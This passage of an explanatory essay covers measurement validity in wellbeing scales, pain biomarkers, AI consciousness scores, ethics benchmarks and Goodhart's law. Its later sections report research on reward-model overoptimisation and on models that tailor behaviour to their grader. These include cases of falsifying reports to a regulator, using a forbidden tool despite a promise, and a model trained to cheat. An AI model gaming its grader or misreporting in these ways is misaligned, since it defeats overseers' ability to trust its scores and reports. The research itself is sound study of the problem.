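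To test how many published results would survive such stretching, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals. For each estimate, such as the difference in satisfaction between employed and unemployed people, they used a computer to search for the smallest stretch that would change the result. They treated a *C* of up to about 0.2 as realistic. In the table, an estimate is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. The last two rows cover only the estimates on which the papers based their conclusions.

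| Change in the result | Possible with any stretch | Possible with a realistic stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate changes direction | about 60% | about 25% |
| Significant estimate becomes insignificant | 24% | 15% |
| Insignificant estimate becomes significant | 60% | 30% |

Realistic stretching reversed the direction of almost none of the significant estimates that the papers relied on. Bond and Lang are therefore right about what order alone allows, but it would be wrong to conclude from their argument that well-supported findings about happiness usually depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Borderline findings are much less secure. About 85 per cent of estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost significance under realistic stretching.

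Comparisons of size are less reliable too. Using 1.2 million responses from the United States, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated how much extra income would make up for the loss of life satisfaction associated with unemployment. If the steps between ratings are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 extra a year. Allowing the steps to vary by realistic amounts gave figures from $186,000 to $312,000. A government could use such ratings to conclude that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but it should be wary of using them to put a price on the loss.

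Michell could reply that people will space sliders along a line even if their feelings have no distances between them. The slider results can't rule this out, and neither can the comparison with height, since height is certainly a quantity. Kaiser and Lepinteur show only that if the steps have sizes, and those sizes are roughly what people say they are, most of the clear findings about who is more satisfied hold.

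### Pain, and the limits of validation by report

Researchers have long hoped to find a biomarker for pain, a measurement of the body or brain that would indicate how much pain someone is in. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant experience, so the obvious way to test a biomarker is to compare it with the patient's own report. In *Why pain biomarkers cannot replace the patient experience*, Vollert, Pogatzki-Zahn and colleagues (2026) hold that self-report will always be the gold standard.

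Woo, in *Towards a holistic understanding of pain in the biomarker age*, agrees that no biomarker can prove or disprove someone's pain but thinks biomarkers can still add useful information. In drug trials, for example, patients who expect relief may report less pain whatever the drug does, and a biological measure might help separate the drug's effect from the effect of expectation. Woo also points out that doctors often doubt the reports of patients from marginalised groups, who might welcome supporting evidence. Vollert and colleagues fear that doctors and insurers will instead use a negative result to dismiss a patient. The same test could lead to either outcome, depending on whether people treat it as additional evidence or as conclusive.

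Pain ratings are an imperfect standard. *Innovations in acute and chronic pain biomarkers* describes rating scales as only moderately reliable. If 70 per cent of the variation in a set of ratings reflected real differences in pain and the rest were random error, even a perfect biomarker would correlate with the ratings at only √0.7, or about 0.84. A researcher who saw this figure could not tell whether the biomarker or the ratings were at fault. If patients also tended to understate their pain in front of a doctor, a biomarker that reproduced the understatement would seem better than one that measured the pain correctly.

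If the errors are random, though, they tend to cancel out over many ratings. A biomarker fitted to hundreds of a patient's ratings could in principle be more accurate than the single rating the patient gives today. Its authority would still come from self-report, but when it conflicted with the patient's latest rating, the rating would not always take precedence.

So far, predicting pain from brain scans seems to work only one person at a time. Suh's *AI Decodes the “Brain Fingerprint” of Chronic Pain* reports that Jae-Joong Lee and colleagues scanned the brains of two people with chronic pain over more than half a year. A model fitted to one person's scans and pain ratings could predict that person's pain, but Woo reports that such models failed when applied to someone else. Two people are too few to show that no shared pattern exists. Still, a doctor could not use one patient's model to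 check another patient's report of pain.

Checking a number against people's reports can show that it differs between states people describe differently, and how often it is wrong among people who can describe them. It cannot show that two people who give the same report feel the same. When doctors apply the number to patients who cannot report at all, they have to assume that those patients' brains work similarly enough to the brains of people who can. That assumption is reasonable for an awake adult who has lost the ability to speak, but riskier for someone with a badly injured brain. This kind of check cannot be used on systems whose reports nobody can trust.

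Newborn babies can't say what they feel, so measures of their pain can't be checked against their own reports. *Biomarkers for assessing pain and pain relief* reviews measures for babies in intensive care, where an error could lead to too little pain relief or too much. Nurses can score a baby's crying and facial expression, and researchers can compare a biomarker with those scores. But a baby in pain may be too ill to cry, and a biomarker that correctly indicated the pain would then seem wrong.

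## Scores for the consciousness and the ethics of AI systems

There is no authoritative reference for whether a language model is conscious or which answers to moral questions are right. People who score AI systems on consciousness or ethics therefore collect judgements from experts or annotators and use a formula to turn them into a number. The systems' own reports of feelings are weak evidence of consciousness, because language models learn from human writing how people talk about their feelings.

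*Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* (Koch, 2026) describes the dominant approach to assessing consciousness in AI systems, which Butlin and colleagues set out in 2025. They derive indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and check whether an AI system has them. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, so a mechanism that broadcasts information this way is an indicator. Other indicators come from theories about feedback loops in perception or about the mind's representations of its own states. The approach assumes that consciousness depends on what a system computes, not on what it is made of.

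### From 206 indicators to one probability

In January 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published the Digital Consciousness Model, which turns such indicators into a probability. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, treat consciousness as either present or absent. The model works like this:

1. Every system starts with the same probability of being conscious, 1/6.
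2. Experts estimate how likely the system is to have each of 206 indicators, such as being carbon-based, representing itself internally, or solving unfamiliar visual puzzles.
3. The indicators count for or against 20 broader features, such as biological similarity, self-modelling and intelligence. Most of them do so through one of 70 narrower subfeatures.
4. Each of 13 stances specifies which features matter for consciousness, and how much. Some stances are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory and integrated information theory. Others are informal, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person.
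5. Under each stance, the model updates the starting probability on the evidence.
6. The model combines the 13 results, giving more weight to the stances that experts find more plausible.

The update in step 5 is Bayesian. It multiplies the odds of consciousness by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the system is conscious divided by its probability if the system is not:

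odds after = odds before × *P*(evidence | conscious) / *P*(evidence | not conscious).

The developers describe the strength of each link in words, which the model converts into numbers. Suppose a feature gives "strong support" and is "strongly demanding", meaning that non-conscious systems seldom have it. Under the model's settings, about three quarters of conscious systems would then have the feature, compared with one ninth of non-conscious ones. Finding the feature multiplies the odds that a system is conscious by about 6.7, and its absence multiplies them by about 0.28. This one feature would therefore raise a probability of 1/6 (odds of 1 to 5) to 57 per cent if present, or lower it to 5 per cent if absent.

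Nobody has counted how many conscious and non-conscious systems have the feature. The developers chose the strengths after reading the literature and consulting specialists. When they tried a version with fewer levels of strength, the results moved in the same direction, but they were much less extreme for the systems that had originally moved furthest from the starting value of 1/6.

The model also treats indicators as independent, given whether the system has the subfeature they point to. Shiller and colleagues recall Wittgenstein's example of a man who checks a newspaper story by buying a second copy of the same paper. If two indicators each triple the odds, the model can multiply the odds by nine, but if the two always occur together, the odds should only triple. The shared subfeature limits this double counting but doesn't remove it.

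### Results for four systems

The developers applied the model to humans, chickens, leading language models of 2024 such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that played a psychotherapist by matching keywords to scripted replies.

| System | Overall | Lowest stance | Highest stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 60% (feedback loops) | 96% (similarity to living organisms) |
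| Chickens | 49% | 20% (thoughts about one's own mental states) | 82% (goal-directed control of a body) |
| 2024 language models | 8% | 2% (similarity to living organisms; electromagnetic fields) | 57% (cognitive complexity) |
| ELIZA | 0.6% | – | 3% (feedback loops) |

The evidence multiplied the odds by about 28 for humans, 4.6 for chickens and 0.43 for language models. Giving all 13 stances equal weight changed only the chickens' figure, which moved slightly to 47 per cent.

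The figure of 85 per cent for humans looks low because the model leaves out the best evidence we have, which is that each of us knows from our own experience that we are conscious. It treats humans as an unfamiliar species about which we know only the indicators.

Few people supplied the data. Sixteen experts answered questions about language models, and only six of them rated every indicator. Two experts rated chickens, and the developers themselves supplied the answers for humans and ELIZA. Another 13 experts rated how plausible the stances are.

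Scores differ so much between stances that the overall figure is a poor guide to any one of them. Language models scored higher than chickens for cognitive complexity and for seeming like a person, and lower under the other 11 stances. The overall figures are also medians across many runs of the model, and for language models an average would be higher. Their score was 57 per cent under one stance, above 1/6 under three more, and at least about 2 per cent under the rest, so a plain average of the 13 must be more than 9 per cent.

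In August 2026, *The Economist* used the same model and indicators with updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version. The January results don't cover later reasoning models or the systems in use at the end of 2026.

### How much comes from the starting point

Evidence that halves the odds, which is slightly weaker than the evidence about language models, leads to very different probabilities from different starting points:

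| Starting probability | Odds before | Odds after | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 198 | 0.5% |
| 1/6 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |

Shiller and colleagues chose a starting probability of 1/6 partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. They warn against concluding that language models have an 8 per cent chance of being conscious. They are more confident about how the systems rank and about whether the evidence raises or lowers the starting probability.

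When a model averages across stances, the starting probability can even affect whether the evidence raises or lowers the estimate that a system is conscious. Suppose the evidence multiplies the odds by 4 under one stance and by 1/4 under another, and the two have equal weight. Starting from a probability of 1/6, the stances give 44 and 5 per cent, so the average rises from 17 to 25 per cent. Starting from 5/6, they give 95 and 56 per cent, so the average falls from 83 to 75 per cent. The developers tested several starting points and found that the direction of the overall results held. That is reassuring about these four systems, but the method doesn't guarantee that the same will be true of others.

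### Why publish a number at all

Shiller and colleagues expect that within several years, governments and companies will have to decide how to treat AI systems, before scientists agree about consciousness. People may harm AI systems by wrongly assuming that they feel nothing, or disadvantage humans and animals by giving consideration to systems that don't feel. An explicit model shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on, and researchers can use it to track how the evidence changes as AI develops. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)* (2026), the team adds that a probability of consciousness can help people decide when to take precautions.

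This last reason fits badly with the team's caution. A rule such as "take precautions above 5 per cent" depends on the absolute figure, which they don't endorse. The evidence about language models gives a probability of 8 per cent if the starting probability is 1/6, but less than 5 per cent if it is 1/10. The ranking can still guide decisions more loosely. For instance, someone who already takes precautions for chickens can ask whether the much weaker evidence for a language model justifies any.

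A commenter on the post objected to the weighted average. Suppose seven-year-olds were asked whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, the 20th or the 200th power of distance. If 60 per cent picked the first answer and 20 per cent picked each of the others, the average would be about 45, which is absurd. The sensible conclusion would be that the children don't know. Shiller replied that the team wanted a result that people with different views could accept, so it did not give extra weight to the stances its members favoured. That is a reason to treat the average as a fair summary of expert opinion, but experts can share a mistake or not know the answer.

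Another reader distrusted all the current theories and saw little reason to move far from any starting point. One of the developers suggested adding this scepticism to the model as a separate stance, under which every feature would be weak evidence. This would move every system's result a little towards 1/6.

### Systems that have learned the signs

The two stances most favourable to language models judge them mainly by their behaviour. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch have warned that systems trained on human text will show signs of feeling whether or not they feel anything.

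Training on human text pushes the likelihood ratio for a language model's reports of feeling towards 1. Suppose a dog guards its paw 80 per cent of the time when the paw hurts and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Seeing the dog guard its paw then multiplies the odds of pain by 8. But if a language model would write "that upset me" 90 per cent of the time whether or not it felt anything, the ratio is 1 and reading the sentence doesn't change the odds that the model felt something.

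Shiller and colleagues point out that ELIZA scored very low even on the stance about seeming like a person, so the model does not give every chatbot a high score. But ELIZA is an easy test because it had only a few scripts and almost none of the listed abilities, whereas the warning concerns systems that have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

A better reply is to look inside the systems. Training on text leads a system to produce the words people use about pain, but it less obviously leads the system to develop any particular internal organisation. *The state of AI consciousness research* surveys work that applies the methods of cognitive science to AI, on the premise that researchers can narrow down the plausible answers without first explaining why experience exists at all. The stances that focus on organisation, including global workspace theory, were less favourable to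 the 2024 models than those that focus on behaviour.

In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) argue from neuroscience that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. If they are right, the stance that gave language models 57 per cent puts too much weight on complex thinking.

### Why nobody can calibrate these probabilities

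A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 8 of every 100 days that the forecaster gave an 8 per cent chance of rain. Koch points out that we can't check the figures for AI this way, because nobody has independently established whether any AI system is conscious. The probabilities may be a reasonable summary of what the experts believe, but nobody can tell whether 8 per cent is too high or too low. A newer calibration process, like the one in the August version, still can't compare the model's results with machines known to be conscious, because there are none.

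Researchers can sometimes calibrate a measure without perfect knowledge of the right answers. Regnault improved thermometers by comparing them with one another, and the philosopher Matthias Michel has argued that researchers can sometimes calibrate measures of consciousness by comparing methods they already partly trust. Koch answers that this works for humans because there are clear contrasts to compare. No machine is generally accepted as conscious, so there is no accepted contrast between conscious and non-conscious machines.

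Love, who holds that science can't measure phenomenal consciousness, objects that combining untestable theories does not make them testable. The developers could agree, since averaging the theories can be a sensible hedge even when nobody can find out which theory is right. They could also answer that some of the theories make testable predictions about human brains.

A successful prediction about brains may not support the part of a theory that applies to machines. Chis-Ciure (2026) proposes in *No Support Beyond Reach* that a successful prediction supports a claim only if its failure would have counted against that claim. In a large experiment comparing global workspace theory with integrated information theory, one of the agreed predictions concerned connections at the back of the cortex. Its failure would have counted against each theory's account of the brain but not against its mathematical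 or computational core, so its success could not support the core. A language model has no cortex, so only the core could apply to it.

Koch makes the related point that even if an indicator accompanied consciousness in every animal, researchers would need a further assumption to expect the same of machines. If consciousness depends only on the right organisation of computations, the indicator should also apply to any machine with that organisation. Researchers would then have to show that the machine has this organisation in enough detail, rather than only a rough resemblance to it.

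*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) proposes another Bayesian framework. It separately assesses whether an indicator makes sense for a system, whether the system has it, and how much evidence having it would provide, which a single rating can conflate. For example, the complexity index used on unresponsive patients requires a magnetic pulse to the cortex. A language model has no cortex, so its lack of a response is not evidence for or against consciousness.

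Koch suggests testing the assumption piece by piece on systems that lie between brains and ordinary computers, such as living neurons connected to a simulated environment, or computer models that follow the wiring of a real brain. Researchers could change the material, the connections or the timing and see whether different indicators still agree. The case for applying the indicators to machines would weaken if they stopped agreeing. Continued agreement is necessary for that case, but it would not be a direct observation of experience.

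### An audit of a brain test moved to a language model

*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (Van Rooyen, 2026) examines a kind of error that is easier to measure, which occurs when researchers apply a brain test to a language model without adapting it. The test is for access, meaning that information becomes available for report and use, not for felt experience.

According to global workspace theory, a faint sound either reaches the workspace or doesn't. At a fixed loudness near the threshold of hearing, the brain's responses should therefore fall into two groups instead of varying smoothly. In the original study, 20 people listened to a vowel at six levels of loudness in noise, and researchers compared statistical models of their brain responses. In the version for language models, a concept that the text describes without naming replaces the vowel, and the number of clues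 in the text replaces the loudness.

The brain test's model of smooth variation assumes a single threshold for everything. Suppose a language model needs about two clues to pick up one concept and about six to pick up another. With four clues, responses to the first concept will mostly be high and responses to the second mostly low. Together, the responses look like two groups, even though the response to each concept rises smoothly with the number of clues.

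Van Rooyen simulated 12,000 datasets in which the responses varied smoothly, so any finding of two states would be an error. The statistical models from the brain test, used unchanged, made this error in 989 datasets, about 8 per cent. Where the concepts' thresholds differed most, they made it in 651 of 1,000 datasets. A version adapted to language models made no such error in the 12,000 datasets and correctly found two states in 599 of 600 datasets that had them, although the two states were easy to detect in all 600.

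The adapted version isn't ready for use, because its uncertainty intervals were too narrow in half of the settings with smooth variation. The error rates also apply only to the simulated conditions, and van Rooyen has not yet published a confirmatory test on a real language model. The audit still shows that a test adapted from brains to machines can fail at its own statistical task without any sign of the failure in its output. Anyone who uses the result of such a test as an indicator in a Bayesian model should know how often the test is wrong.

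### How moral verdicts become a percentage

Ethics scores for AI usually come from benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a dataset, in which each item is labelled with the desired response, and a metric that turns a system's responses into a score (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). The usual metric is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the total. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a test in which a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. A moral benchmark can work the same way, with "acceptable" and "wrong" as the labels.

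A benchmark might have 100 short scenarios, each labelled with the majority verdict of five annotators. The annotators are unanimous on 60 scenarios, such as someone robbing a neighbour, and split three to two on the other 40, such as someone telling a white lie to spare a friend's feelings. One model matches the label on all 60 unanimous cases and 20 of the disputed ones. Another matches it on all 40 disputed cases but only 40 of the unanimous ones. Both score 80 per cent, so the score doesn't show whether a model departs from the majority on cases that divide the annotators or on cases like the robbery, where they all agree.

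A different metric could keep this information. Stoltz and colleagues describe a language test in which people rate the similarity of pairs of sentences from 1 to 5, and the score is the correlation between their ratings and the model's. A moral benchmark could likewise record how many annotators condemned each act and compare that with how strongly the model condemned it, although the annotators might still all be mistaken.

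An average can also hide a weakness in one area. If a benchmark has 900 questions about honesty and 100 about cruelty, a model that correctly answers 95 per cent of the honesty questions but only 35 per cent of the cruelty questions will score 89 per cent overall.

To judge whether such a score measures ethics, readers need to know what its makers meant by "ethical". Branford and Kraft describe a procedure from Wallach and colleagues in which researchers start from the various meanings of a word, choose a precise definition for their purpose, and only then design the test and check it against that definition. To test honesty, for example, they would have to decide whether a literally true but misleading statement counts as a lie. Moral disagreements arise while researchers are choosing the definition, before anyone has written a test question.

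Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in 2025. According to Branford and Kraft, more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and slightly less than half had no argument or evidence that they measured it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports from the same review that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so a lead of two points may be due to chance.

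These figures cover language-model benchmarks in general, many of which measure something easier to define than ethics, so there is little reason to expect moral benchmarks to do better.

### Whether a good rubric is enough

Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, object that ethics benchmarks test how models label scenarios, not how they act in them. Their framework scores AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as managing someone's email. An agent may complete 95 per cent of its tasks and still read private messages it didn't need to open.

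Raters using the framework score an agent's actions on four or five criteria in each of five areas. They give 0 if the agent violates a criterion, 1 if it meets the criterion partly or inconsistently, and 2 if it clearly meets it. The score for an area is the agent's points divided by the maximum, times 10. An agent with 2, 2, 1 and 0 in one area has 5 points out of 8, which gives 6.25. The overall score is a weighted sum, with 25 per cent each for preserving human control and avoiding harm, 20 per cent for honesty, and 15 per cent each for privacy and accountability.

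An agent that gets full marks on everything except harm avoidance, where it gets 0, would therefore score 7.5 out of 10. Pallikala and Hariprasad ask evaluators to report the evidence along with the scores, so anyone who read the evidence would see the problem.

They also answer the common objection that ethics is too subjective to measure reliably, arguing that reliability is "a property of a well-specified rubric, not of the construct itself". This is partly true, since two raters will probably agree more often about whether an agent asked for confirmation before deleting a file than about whether it "respected autonomy".

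But reliability also depends on the cases. Pallikala and Hariprasad plan to measure it with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two raters agree (*p*ₒ) with how often they would agree by chance (*p*ₑ):

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose two raters each pass half of the agents and agree on 85 per cent of them. Chance would produce 50 per cent agreement, so kappa is 0.35/0.5, or 0.70, the target that Pallikala and Hariprasad set. Suppose the raters then use the same rubric on better agents, each pass 90 per cent, and again agree on 85 per cent. Chance would now produce 82 per cent agreement, and kappa falls to 0.17. The rubric is the same in both cases, so its wording can't be the only thing that determines reliability.

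Raters can understand a criterion in the same way and still disagree about how to apply it. Proportionality, for example, is one of the criteria for harm avoidance, and two raters may disagree about how much risk to a stranger is acceptable for a user's convenience. A stricter rule could make them agree by fixing an answer to that moral question, but the answer might be wrong.

Even perfect agreement between raters wouldn't show that the rubric measures ethics, since they could also agree completely on how many times an agent wrote "please". More realistically, an agent might ask for confirmation before every trivial step, until its user approves everything without reading. Two raters might both give it full marks for seeking confirmation, although the user has less real control than before. Raters who share a background may also share a blind spot, and their agreement would then make a mistaken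 score seem correct.

Establishing validity requires evidence from outside the ratings. Pallikala and Hariprasad have not yet tested their framework on real agents, but one of their planned checks could provide such evidence. They describe two agents extracting totals from a folder of invoices. One opens only the files it needs, asks before deleting anything and keeps a record. The other exports unrelated personal information, deletes a file without asking and leaves no record. They say the framework will need revision if its scores fail to distinguish known cases like these.

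Passing this check would show only that the rubric scores easy cases correctly, as the Digital Consciousness Model does when it ranks humans above ELIZA. Still, people with very different moral theories can agree that the second agent behaved worse. Researchers who score consciousness have no comparable pair of machines, because most people would accept that ELIZA feels nothing, but no machine is known to feel anything.

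## What happens when a system optimises the metric

A rubric that ranks a careful AI agent above a careless one may stop doing so once a developer has trained agents to score well on it. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, which can include behaviour nobody meant to reward. A small omission in a metric that a system optimises can therefore do more harm than a large omission in one that people only read.

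In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone uses it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and apply it much more widely. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the name covers.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Suppose a family chooses the care home with the highest comfort rating out of many. Ratings depend on real comfort but also on luck, such as who happened to answer on a good day, so the top home is probably both comfortable and lucky. If real differences account for 70 per cent of the variation in ratings, and comfort and luck both follow bell curves, homes rated 10 points above the mean will on average be only 7 points above it in real comfort. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, and it affects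 every inexact measure. The family may be disappointed, but the top-rated home is still their best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since Bayes' theorem can correct the estimate.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. Residents with two hours of company a day may be happier than residents with one. But a manager who infers that more company is always better and schedules fourteen hours a day will exhaust them.

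In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the metric in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. For example, nurses score a baby's pain partly from its facial expression. A drug that paralysed the facial muscles would lower the score without reducing the pain, because the grimace is only an effect of the pain.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with aims of its own. If a foundation gives grants to whoever scores highest on an altruism questionnaire, people who want the money will learn which answers score well. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras for the reward, though the story may be a legend.

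El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form that applies depends on the tails of the metric's error, meaning how often very large errors occur.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that fools a grader into giving it top marks. If a system writes 10 answers and keeps the one with the highest mark, there is a 1 per cent chance that any of them contains the trick. If it writes 5,000, the chance is over 99 per cent. The longer search then loses whatever a shorter one would have gained if the tricky answers are of average quality, and does worse than choosing at random if the trick is a confident lie.

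### A metric that leaves out a valued good

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions an incomplete metric must eventually do harm. They compare its designers to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved when his food did. Their theorem has these assumptions:

- People care about several things, and more of each is better.
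- All of these things draw on shared resources, so at some point more of one means less of another.
- The metric counts some of the things and omits at least one.
- The metric never changes, and the system raises it as far as it can go.
- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted thing can fall far enough to do serious damage.

True value then eventually falls below any given level, whichever things the metric omits and whatever algorithm the system uses. This happens because, as long as some of an omitted good remains, the system can give up a little of it to gain a little of something the metric counts.

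As a small example with the same structure, suppose a care home has 10 hours of staff time a day to divide between pain relief (*a*) and company (*b*). Each extra hour of either does less good than the one before, so let the true value be √*a* + √*b*. The home's metric counts only *a*.

| Hours of pain relief (the metric) | Hours of company | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
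| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Moving from 5 and 5 hours to 10 and 0 doubles the metric, but true value falls from 4.47 to 3.16. A home that started at 1 and 9 would gain at first, because true value rises until the hours are equal. Anyone who compared the metric with true value during that stretch would see both rise.

The loss in this example has a limit, because a day without company is only so bad. Some goods are more like Midas's food, and a sum of logarithms shows how much worse the loss can then be. If true value were the sum of the logarithms of *a* and *b*, it would be 3.22 with 5 hours for each and −2.30 with only a hundredth of an hour for company, and it would keep falling without limit as company approached zero. If true value were instead *a* + *b*, every division of the 10 hours would be worth 10 and the incomplete metric would do no harm.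 The harm an incomplete metric does therefore depends on how well one good can make up for another, which is also what philosophers disagree about when they debate whether values fit on one scale.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. True value is highest, at 20, when each of the four is 5. If the metric counts only revenue and engagement quality, and none of the four can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, a total of 14.1. In their simulations, true value eventually fell whichever two of the four the metric counted.

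### Where the theorem does not apply

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when a system has to leave every omitted good exactly as it is, any gain in the metric is a real gain. Even a rough minimum helps. If the care home must provide at least 4 hours of company, maximising the metric gives 6 hours of pain relief and a true value of 4.45, very close to the best possible. But someone has to know which goods to protect, and designers often omit a good because they haven't thought of it or can't measure it.

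Stopping early also works. A home that starts at 1 and 9 and stops at 5 and 5 reaches the best division, even though the metric it follows leaves out company. But someone must notice when to stop without any signal from the metric.

A third remedy is to revise the metric as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a good's sensitivity as how much true value an extra unit adds, relative to the resources it uses. With one hour of pain relief and nine of company, another hour of pain relief adds 0.41 to true value and the lost hour of company subtracts 0.17, so the metric should count pain relief. They prove that if the metric always counts the most sensitive goods, small improvements in it are real improvements until an omitted good becomes as sensitive as the counted ones. In the care home, that happens at five hours of each, when true value can't rise any further.

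This guarantee requires that the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. A system that wastes resources could destroy much of a good that the metric leaves out for a tiny gain in the metric. In the worst case, the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

The theorem also fails when goods rise together. If nurses talk with residents while treating their pain, the same hour provides both pain relief and company, so the system can't increase one by cutting the other. Many moral goods may be linked like this, at least up to a point. For example, a doctor who explains a treatment honestly also makes it easier for the patient to choose.

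A metric that includes every valued good can still be dangerous, because its weights can be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding a means as though it were an end can cause severe failure, even when the reward is small. For example, an AI system might run a charity that pays for eye operations. The system's metric gives 100 points for each operation and 5 points for each day the charity has enough money in the bank to pay for one. Each operation empties the account, which takes 50 days to refill. Operating whenever possible earns about 2 points a day and never operating earns 5, so a system that maximises its average score will keep the money and never pay for an operation.

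### Over-optimised reward models

AI developers met these problems early because they train language models against learned scores. These scores come from a reward model, a language model that has learned to predict which of two answers people will prefer and gives each answer a number. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a system optimises that score too far.

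The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard because asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised answers against the small models, either by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to produce answers that score highly, or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

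The gold score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept climbing. When the system kept the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the system's original ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to zero at *α*/*β*, so going twice as far as the best distance cancels the entire gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

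Larger reward models and more data raised the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising the system for moving away from its original answers had the same effect as stopping the optimisation early. More capable systems did not over-optimise noticeably more than less capable ones.

Regressional Goodhart with bell-shaped noise can't explain the fall on its own, because the gold score would have grown more slowly than the small model's score but would not have fallen. Either at least one other mechanism contributed, or the noise had a different shape.

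The gold standard in this experiment was itself a score from a language model, yet optimisation still made the smaller models' scores diverge from it. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't depend on values that numbers can't express. Because the gold standard came from a model, the experiment provides no direct evidence of whether people would have found the over-optimised answers worse.

### Models that follow their grader

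Since Gao and colleagues compared scores, researchers have asked what a system learns to pursue when a grader scores its behaviour throughout training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. In one example, a model had to produce a random odd number, but it answered 4 when a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

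Such an example proves little by itself, since a model may distrust a prompt or be confused by it. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by further training. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing repeated steps in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code in response to prompts that didn't mention these preferences.

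The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies used the style in question. If the copy that believed graders like list comprehensions used them 80 per cent of the time, and the other copy 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a single copy might use more list comprehensions only from having read so much about them.

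The researchers applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the invented documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional European regulation, the gap stayed comparatively flat and near zero. Training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

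The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Whether the grader was supposed to reward honesty or finishing the task at any cost had little effect on an early version's honesty, but much more on a late version's. A model like this could get an excellent honesty score from a grader it believed valued honesty, but the score would be a poor guide to what it would do under a different grader or none.

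Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose habits they knew. An open model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, which had learned the cheating less thoroughly, changed much less. They also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

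The finding about o3 comes from a single training run and may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Training can evidently produce reward-seeking, but there is no reason yet to think that all training with scores does.

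### Why such traits might spread

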